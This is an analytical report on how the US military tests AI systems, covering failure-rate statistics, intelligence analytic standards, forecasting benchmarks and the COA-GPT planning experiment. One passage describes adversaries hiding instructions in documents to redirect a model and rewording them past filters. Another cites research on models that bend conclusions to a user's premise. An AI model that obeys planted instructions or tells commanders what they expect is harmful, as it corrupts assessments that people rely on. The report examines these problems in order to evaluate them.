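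The department has been trying to buy better testing tools. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a March request from its Defense Innovation Unit for a "harness" that could put any supplier's model through the same tests. The harness would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. It would also simulate failing networks and attack the models with hostile prompts. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the project, Mystic Depot, includes hard-to-game benchmarks for work at three classification levels.

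### How many clean trials are enough

Even when testers agree on what counts as a failure, they may need a very large number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor system can therefore pass a short test by luck. To limit this risk, testers can find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

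p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean trials the bound is still about 3 percent. Lower bounds require many more trials:

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers apply only if the system never fails during testing. With one failure, testers would need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1 percent.

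A failure rate just under 1 percent may still be too high. A system that had passed 299 trials without a failure could produce nearly ten faulty targets on a day like the first of the Iran campaign, which had roughly 1,000 Maven targets.

If a grader needs 20 minutes to judge each draft order, the 2,995 trials needed to show a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 1,000 hours, or 21 working days for a team of six. That is nearly all of the 30 days that the January strategy allows for adopting a new model.

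The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 supply problems and word each in ten ways, for 300 trials. If the model handles all ten wordings of a problem the same way, the testers have learned about only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate after no failures is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Running one problem 300 times would show how much the answers to that problem vary, but nothing about other problems.

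### Why war breaks the test's assumptions

The formula works only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose a planner fails 0.5 percent of the time when the network is working and 10 percent of the time when the enemy is jamming it. If 5 percent of the test cases involve jamming, the measured failure rate is about 1 percent. If the enemy jams the network 60 percent of the time in a war, the same software will fail 6.2 percent of the time.

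Testers could correct for this if they knew how often each condition would occur, but they usually cannot know that beforehand. According to CSET, combat data is scarce, commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces, and deception and sensor placement can skew the data they do get. AI systems are also prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. For example, an image model trained on desert photographs may do badly in a jungle.

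Random trials estimate how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but an enemy will look for failures. If an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of netting makes lorries look like rocket launchers, it can use that netting everywhere, and a one-in-a-thousand error becomes routine. A team playing the enemy can find some of these weaknesses before fielding, but its attacks do not give a reliable failure rate, because the real enemy may find a different weakness.

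### When to test again

A test result belongs to a particular version of the system, with particular data and users. The Department of Defense manual requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after fielding. For a planning system, at least the following changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers a new version of the model | Any behaviour may have changed, including refusals | The full set of tests |
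| Staff or contractors rewrite the model's standing instructions | A fix for one task can damage another | Tests of the affected task and a sample of the others |
| The system gets a new data source | The model receives different inputs | Tests with that source, including missing and false entries |
| An agent gets a new tool or permission | Its errors can now alter other systems | Tests of the new actions and of how staff reverse them |
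| Engineers compress the model to run on smaller computers | Compression can change its output | A comparison with the original on the same cases |
| The unit moves to a new region or faces a new enemy | The old test cases no longer resemble use | New cases from that setting |
| Users find a new kind of failure | The original tests missed it | The failed case and others like it |

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, suggest having software rerun the tests whenever the model changes. This takes little effort for checks a computer can score, such as truck capacity, but human graders would still have to judge the drafted orders. If the department adopts several new models a year, the graders may not finish with one before the next arrives. A sensible compromise would be to repeat every automatic check after each change and reserve human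 grading for the tasks where an error would do the most harm.

Old test results are still useful after an update because they show where the previous version was weak. But the 299 trials that the previous version passed do not count as trials of the new version, which may have a higher failure rate. Only new trials can show that it does not.

### AI criteria for technology readiness

The department already rates the maturity of new technology on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. The scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system has worked in operation. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that this scale works poorly for AI. A model could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its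 training data.

Browne and Bailey would add five criteria:

- **Alignment.** The system's goals and outputs match the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence.** Test evidence supports trust in the system, and its users know how it fails.
- **Governance.** Named people control its versions, monitor it in use and can switch it off.
- **Data readiness.** The training and test data cover the conditions it will meet.
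- **Human readiness.** Operators and commanders have trained with it and know its limits.

The last three would reveal problems that can go unnoticed in a successful demonstration. A planning system might perform well for its developers but fail in a brigade whose staff have never practised with it.

However, the proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. It sets no minimum score for any criterion. The criteria are meant to work as gates, but a system could still enter service with a partial result on one of them if the need were urgent and officials documented the shortfall. Browne and Bailey also acknowledge that governance checks can turn into box-ticking. They wrote the framework for AI with narrow tasks, although they discuss language models' errors. They did not try it on a real system. The framework would be more useful for making officials state which risks they are accepting than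 for measuring how safe a system is.

### The operational test office

The Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, independently assesses whether new weapons work before troops get them. It oversees the services' testing and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, but it does not decide whether to field a system.

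In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Reports of the cut's size vary because they start from different numbers. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) counts 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, 94 people worked there before the cut, 12 of them military. By any of these counts, the office lost about half its staff or more, though it later regained some posts.

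The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that some had finished testing and others had merged or ended, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, often outside their expertise. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months, according to the Warren letter.

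GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Former officials told Defense One that the change might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). The services still run their own tests, but a second opinion may matter more than usual for AI because so few people have experience testing it.

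### Few published results

No official operational test report on Maven appears to be public. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has entries for two other command systems, the Global Command and Control System and the Army's command-post software, but none for Maven among its department-wide or Army programmes. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026.

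Maven has been used extensively in exercises. C4ISRNET counted at least ten rounds of Scarlet Dragon, the Army exercises that shaped it. Such exercises help developers improve the software, but they are not an independent test of the version that troops receive. Making Maven a program of record may bring more formal testing, but outsiders cannot easily find out who would be responsible for it. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the department declined in November 2026 to confirm who directs the Maven program.

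In the GAO survey of ten AI projects, officials from six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so this is not necessarily a bad sign. The survey does not show whether the other four had fewer risks or had looked less carefully.

NSPM-11 directs the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard testing methods by 3 October 2026, with review by the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. These methods may eventually make results easier to compare. It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline. The memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so the methods could exist without the public knowing. It also calls for planning an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

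### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth has defended less testing before fielding as a trade between two kinds of risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times. Troops who wait two years for a tested planner meanwhile rely on spreadsheets and incomplete stock reports, which also cause mistakes. A test that compares the new system with perfection does not account for those mistakes.

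Use in the field can also reveal problems that tests miss, such as requests that testers did not anticipate and data faults that simulations leave out. Even the department's critics want testing spread over a system's life rather than a return to one long test at the end. DOT&E wants to use data from the first fielded versions of a system, build diagnostics into software, and largely merge the separate stages of testing. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers earlier, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for their views.

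Field use produces evidence only if someone collects it and can tell when the system was wrong. Staff soon learn whether a convoy arrived, but they may never learn that a building the software marked as a command post was a school, or that a better course of action existed. Unnoticed errors then count as successes. Merging the stages also makes it easier for a system to go into service without the final test. Staff at the test office warned GAO that the services might use rapid acquisition routes to avoid that test. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the main rapid route.

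Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can slow adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and eventually work around it.

How much testing a system needs before it is fielded depends on whether people can notice and reverse its mistakes. The department could reasonably field ammunition-planning software early if a clerk checks each order, the software logs every plan and the old process stays available. It should require much more evidence before fielding software that recommends strikes, because troops cannot undo a strike and may not find out that it was a mistake.

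## How reliable machine-generated intelligence assessments are

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about something that the people asking cannot check, such as whether an enemy rocket battery has moved. Sometimes events soon prove it right or wrong, but often nobody finds out. Intelligence agencies therefore judge assessments partly by how the analyst reached them, using written standards that predate language models. Those standards are also a fair test of machine-written assessments.

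### The standard for human analysts

The main American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Congress required such standards in a 2004 reform law, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*, and Directive 203 was still on its official list in July 2026.

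Suppose a commander asks whether an enemy rocket battery has moved into a valley that supply convoys use. Under the directive, an analyst must identify the sources and describe what affects their quality, such as age, bias and possible deception. The analyst must separate what the sources reported ("a drone photographed three long vehicles under netting") from assumptions ("only rocket units here use that netting") and from the judgement ("the battery has probably moved"). The report should consider other plausible explanations, such as decoys or ordinary lorries, and list evidence that would change the conclusion.

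Analysts have to express two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst with one blurred photograph might think it likely that the battery has moved but have low confidence in that assessment. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For likelihood, analysts have to choose from fixed terms:

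| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Directive 203 covers the analytic products of the intelligence agencies. A label that Maven puts on a vehicle for a targeting officer is probably not an analytic product, so the officer may get an identification without the sourcing or alternatives that a written report on the same vehicle would need.

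ODNI issued a separate directive on AI, Intelligence Community Directive 505, in January 2025. It makes intelligence personnel accountable for analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Where relevant, AI systems must also enable staff to follow Directive 203, so machine-written analysis is not held to a lower standard. But Directive 505's rules on managing risk rely on NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 rescinded, so it is unclear how many of them still apply.

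Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered reference whenever a judgement depends on a source. In December 2024 ODNI added a standard for public and commercial data. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*, it explains how to cite AI-generated reports, including the output of classifiers and generative models. However, a reference to an AI summary is of limited use unless the reader can trace the summary to the original reports.

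### From collection to judgement

A system that answers a commander's question goes through roughly four steps. Sensors and people collect information, software retrieves the items that seem relevant, a language model summarises them, and the same model or another forms a judgement. Each step can introduce errors that are hard to see in the finished assessment.

| Step | Error | Example | Possible check |
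|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Data is out of date | The photograph is three days old, but the database shows only the date of upload | Store the time when the sensor took it |
| Collection | The enemy plants false evidence | The vehicles are wooden decoys | Look for evidence that is hard to fake |
| Retrieval | One report counts as several | Two other headquarters repeat the drone report in their own words | Trace every report to its original source |
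| Retrieval | The model invents or misuses a source | It cites a real report that never mentions the valley | Have software look up each reference and a person read the passage |
| Summary | Caveats disappear | "May have moved, according to an untested source" becomes "has moved" | Compare the summary with the original wording |
| Judgement | The model is overconfident | It calls the move "almost certain" on the basis of one photograph | Compare earlier claims with what happened |
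| Judgement | The model agrees with the user's premise | An officer asks for signs that the battery has left, and the model finds some | Ask the opposite question as well |

Duplicate reports are dangerous because they look like confirmation. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that the battery is in the valley at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. A drone takes photographs like this one 90 percent of the time when a battery is there and 30 percent of the time when it is not, so the photograph triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

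If the model also retrieves the two reports that repeat the photograph and treats all three as independent, the odds become 27 to 4, or about 87 percent. On ODNI's scale, the judgement rises from "unlikely" to "very likely" without any new evidence. A language model does not normally do this calculation, but a statement that "three reports confirm the move" can have the same effect on a reader.

Human-written assessments can also be unreliable. Before the 2003 invasion, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied largely on one defector's false account. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* argues that finished reports leave out much of an analyst's most important work, such as the alternatives considered and the doubts about sources. It proposes AI tools that record each step so that others can search and audit the analysis. This could work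 for retrieval and summary, where the software can log which passages it used. Recording the judgement step is harder, because a language model's written explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

Models may differ more in how well they combine evidence than in how well they find it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had models forecast real events and used another language model to grade their reasoning. Human graders checked a random 170 predictions without knowing the machine's marks. The models were about equally good at using sources, extracting evidence and recognising uncertainty, but differed much more in how well they combined the evidence. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.95 points on combining evidence but by only 0.12 on use of sources, and the two tied on extraction. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but a headquarters that tests only whether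 its system retrieves the right reports could still miss weaknesses in how the system combines them.

A tendency to agree with the user is a separate weakness, and a good test score may not reveal it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) gave 14 leading models invented data with a known correct answer. It measured how often each model reached that answer under neutral conditions, and whether the model kept its conclusions when pushed towards a particular one. The models that did best under neutral conditions were often the ones that changed their conclusions most under pressure. An agency that buys the highest-scoring model could therefore get one that is more likely to tell commanders what they expect to hear.

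The study uses invented data, which is less messy than real intelligence, and does not compare the models with human analysts. Analysts also face pressure from their superiors. Directive 203 therefore requires independence from politics and gives ODNI an ombudsman to hear analysts' complaints about such pressure. An officer who phrases a question badly, however, may not realise that he has influenced the model.

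### Rare targets and false alarms

Much of the evidence in a military assessment comes from image classifiers. How far a user can trust their labels depends on both the software and how common the targets are.

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 objects in satellite photographs, of which 100 are military. It finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others as military.

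| | Military | Not military | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the classifier's 585 flags are right, or about 15 percent. Yet it labels 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy. Software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate, because only 100 of the objects should be flagged.

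Even if the classifier found all 100 military objects, the share of correct flags would rise to only 17 percent. To make 90 percent of the flags correct while still finding 90 of the 100, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

A second check can do more if it makes different mistakes. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged objects, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would keep 81 real targets and about 25 false ones. About 77 percent of the remaining flags would then be correct. The gain would be smaller if both models were trained on the same photographs and shared many mistakes.

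The share of flags that are correct also depends on location. Near the front, perhaps half of 10,000 objects are military. The same classifier would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones there, so about 95 percent of its flags would be right. An operator who learned to trust it there and then moved to a city behind the lines would trust flags that are mostly wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to human analysts, but they work more slowly. An analyst with the same error rates who looked at 200 objects a day would raise about 10 false alarms daily. The software could produce all 495 in minutes, and someone would then have to review them.

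Public comparisons of people and image-recognition software on the same task are rare and old. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, with Maven falling below 30 percent in snow. Maven's developers have had years to improve the software since those tests. The figures also do not show what share of the objects identified as tanks were in fact tanks, which depends on how often the soldiers and the software mistook other objects for tanks.

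### When 80 percent means 80 percent

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its claims prove true. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to 200 claims and about 160 prove true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 130 (65 percent) prove true, it is overconfident.

Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. In the satellite example, a model that gave every object a 1 percent chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of the 10,000 are military, but it would not help anyone find them. A useful model also has to give higher probabilities to the military objects than to the others.

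A percentage on a screen may never have been tested against outcomes. Developers can adjust a classifier's confidence scores to match how often it is right in their test data. A language model's "80 percent" is generated text, and only a record of outcomes can show whether such assessments are right 80 percent of the time. Even a good adjustment can stop working in a new setting. A classifier calibrated near the front, where about 95 percent of its flags are correct, might still show 95 percent in a city where only 15 percent are.

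Checking calibration requires many claims whose truth eventually becomes known. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 80 percent confidence to 50 claims could easily get anywhere from 34 to 45 of them right by chance. An agency would need nearly 700 claims at that confidence level to measure the true frequency to within three percentage points. It may not have that many confirmed answers about enemy positions, especially for one model version in one region.

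### AI in forecasting tournaments

Public forecasting tournaments are the largest source of evidence on machine judgement because every question eventually gets an answer. Many of them use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

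Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has repeatedly matched teams of professional forecasters against teams of bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series of head-to-head scores, in which zero would be a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Round | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
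| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer 2026 round, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much more than 90% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be a few points better or worse than the professionals, but a true gap as large as the 20 points of 2025 is very unlikely.

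The average bot is much weaker. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A headquarters would therefore need evidence about the particular system it plans to use.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match them in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models that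 search for evidence and then generate arguments for a forecast.

Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are closer to intelligence work than the other half of ForecastBench's questions, which concern data series such as share prices.

The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but a live contest with teams would be a fairer comparison. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters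 for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed out that professionals were still beating bots on Metaculus by a large margin, but the two 2026 rounds have since made that point out of date.

The objection that forecasting systems may copy market prices matters more for intelligence work. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for many questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system could score well by repeating the price it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they received. None beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it, so the human forecasters did not clearly improve on the market price either.

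Neither result shows how well people or machines would judge whether a battery is in a valley, because a headquarters asking that question has no market price to copy. The Financial Times ran a related test on American interest-rate decisions, and by Good Judgment's account the AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers. In September 2025 the superforecasters held their forecast of a rate cut at 100 percent while the AI fell below 90. The superforecasters were right, though one correct forecast proves little. An intelligence analyst could not have given a forecast of 100 percent, because Directive 203's scale stops at 99.

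Results from single tournaments also depend on luck. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI superforecasters are here*. In spring, humans had taken the first two places. Some of the Cup's questions are geopolitical ones that an intelligence officer might get, such as whether the United States will attack Iran.

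In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he knows the field well but also has an interest in the result.

Some of the evidence comparing AI with human forecasters is weaker than it looks, whichever side it favours. Tests on past events can leak the answers to the model, for instance through web pages edited afterwards. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of Metaculus's results, questions claims that AI beat superforecasters in such tests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that hired experts far outperformed OpenAI's o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 (lower is better). But 0.0225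 was the experts' median, and their mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's score. A few confident mistakes raise a mean a lot but barely change a median. The experts also answered only some of the questions, so neither their median nor their mean is directly comparable with o3's score.

The best AI systems are now probably about as good as strong human forecasters at predicting public events over weeks or months. This is useful for questions such as whether a government will fall or a port will close. But many military questions concern hidden facts about the present, such as what is under camouflage netting, and the answer can depend on a single sensor. Forecasting tournaments also mostly lack an opponent trying to fool the forecasters.

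### Deceptive inputs

Directive 203 treats "possible denial and deception" as part of judging a source, because an enemy has reasons to hide real activity and display false activity. In the valley example, the photograph raised the chance of a battery from 20 to 43 percent. If the enemy placed decoys that produce the same kind of photograph in half of the valleys without a battery, such a photograph would appear in 65 percent of all valleys without a battery instead of 30 percent. Seeing one would then raise the chance to only about 26 percent. A model that has learned how real batteries look, but not how often this enemy uses decoys, would still put the chance at 43 percent.

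Language models give an enemy more ways to distort an assessment. An enemy can post the same false story on many websites so that a retrieval system finds sources that seem to agree. An enemy can also hide instructions in a document, such as a command to ignore reports about a particular valley, which a person would recognise as suspicious but a model might follow. Filters can catch some of this text, but the enemy can reword it to get past them.

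People can also be deceived. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais instead of Normandy. But with software, an enemy may be able to practise first. If a headquarters uses a commercial model, the enemy can often use the same model or a closely related one, try hundreds of decoys or false reports on it, and keep the ones that work.

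AI can also make deception harder to sustain. A decoy battery needs no ammunition lorries, leaves different tracks and does not radio for supplies. Software that compares photographs, signals and traffic over several weeks could detect these differences in more places than a team of analysts could watch. This works best when the sources are independent and the enemy has not faked all of them.

### Machine-written intelligence

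The CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed this in April 2026 and said the agency would build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency tested 300 AI projects in a year, and its planned assistants will help analysts draft assessments and verify findings, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Ellis said people would continue to make the important decisions. Neither article includes a measure of the AI-generated report's accuracy.

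Supporters of machine-generated assessments emphasise coverage and speed. A staff that receives 10,000 documents a day will leave most of them unread, so without a machine summary there is often no summary. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and distribution at the same time instead of one after the other. That would get warnings to commanders sooner, but it would remove the pauses in which an editor or a second analyst might question a claim before it spreads.

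The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argues that waiting is also risky. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he said, as quoted in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). As with early fielding, the argument is stronger for tasks where mistakes soon become visible, such as translation that a linguist can spot-check.

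Supporters also claim that machines are more consistent than people, which is more convincing for checking the form of an assessment than for judging its substance. Software can apply the same checklist to every report at any hour, and it could flag each judgement that lacks a source or an alternative explanation. But a model's conclusions can change with the wording of the question and from one run to the next.

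Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, makes the sceptical case in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the same CIA journal. AI assessments sound authoritative, Pfaff argues, so analysts may give them too much weight. Generative models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and analysts who share them can spread a false sense of understanding. This challenges the common defence that AI helps analysts consider more alternatives, because ten fluent explanations for the vehicles in the valley are useful only if someone has the time and evidence to rule most of them out.

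Machine-generated assessments can also be falsely precise. A model's estimate of a 73 percent chance that a battery is present looks better informed than an analyst's "likely", even if both are based only on the same drone photograph. Exact numbers can carry real information, since superforecasters tend to use finer steps than ordinary forecasters, who favour multiples of ten. An agency can test whether a model's precision is informative by rounding its past forecasts to ODNI's seven bands and scoring them again. If the scores are no worse, the extra digits added no information.

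A headquarters could collect more relevant evidence than the tournaments provide by having its analysts and its AI system independently answer the same questions from the same reports. The questions would have to be ones that events settle within days, such as whether a bridge is passable or a battery will fire from a certain area. After several hundred questions, the staff could compare the two sets of Brier scores and see which kinds of question the analysts and the system each handled badly. They would still have little evidence about how reliably either answers questions that events never settle.

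## How reliable AI advice on courses of action is

Advice on what to do about a rocket battery is harder to grade than an assessment of where the battery is, which is either true or false. A headquarters carries out only one of its candidate plans, so it never learns how the others would have gone, and a good plan can fail through bad luck. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect measures: whether a plan could work at all, how it performs in a simulation, how experts rate it, or whether the system gives the same advice twice.

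### How COA-GPT produces a plan

COA-GPT, an experiment by the US Army's research laboratory, is a well-documented example. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, connected two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to a modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II. In the test scenario, 16 friendly units have to cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Planning takes four steps:

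1. The staff enter the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its position. Standing instructions add short extracts from military doctrine and require a command for every friendly unit.
2. Within seconds, the model writes one or more plans. Each has a name, a summary and one command per unit, either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.
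3. A person looks at a plan on a map and types in changes, and the model rewrites it.
4. Once the person approves a plan, the game plays it out several times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

The score adds 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advances over a bridge. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit that is destroyed or retreats across a bridge.

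The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times, and with programs that had learned it by trial and error. The strongest of those programs needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. COA-GPT had no such training, yet its text-only version outscored all of those programs on average without human help. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below the human expert. COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did, perhaps because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the game.

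### The limits of a game score

The 3.4 percent gap is less precise than it looks. Each version of COA-GPT played 50 games, but it used only five plans, each run ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan give similar results. Five plans are too few to show whether the model is slightly worse than the expert, slightly better or about equal.

The human feedback also contained much of the tactical thinking. The researchers gave the model the same two instructions for every plan. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft. The second was to guard one bridge with the scout and split most of the remaining force against the enemy's artillery. The score after feedback therefore measures both how good the model's own ideas were and how well it carried out a person's.

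The enemy followed a simple script in which ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while aircraft flew a set patrol. A real commander who saw tanks massing at one bridge would probably move guns there or blow up the bridge. The model also received the position of every enemy unit, which no headquarters has in war. Wargame designers have not solved this problem either. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, as saying the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for one's own side.

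The mission was to seize an objective, but the published scoring rule gives no points for holding it. It also leaves out civilian deaths, ammunition used, and whether the surviving units could fight the next day. A plan could score well by destroying enemy units without ever reaching the objective.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares this kind of measurement to the body counts of the Vietnam War. American units exaggerated how many enemies they had killed because their superiors treated the count as a measure of progress. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, doesn't reject numbers altogether. He cites research on 752 battles in which force ratios helped explain who won, but notes that morale, surprise and leadership also matter and are very hard to quantify. The danger of being misled by a measure grows when software searches many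 plans for the highest score, because the search will also find plans whose high scores come from mistakes in the scoring rule.

COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when the Army tried it at a large exercise in California. Planners could now draw their intentions on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team remains a major hurdle. The announcement gave no performance figures. Newer language models may plan much better than GPT-4 did, but the 2024 scores cannot show by how much.

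### Air Force trials against human planners

The Air Force has compared AI tools with people in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In May 2026 it added a larger version, MASH, which combined several tools.

| Trial | Speed | Share of usable output |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | AI about seven times faster | No more mistakes than people, by the Air Force's account |
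| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | 70% for one tool; accuracy overall on a par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Not published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not published | Not published |

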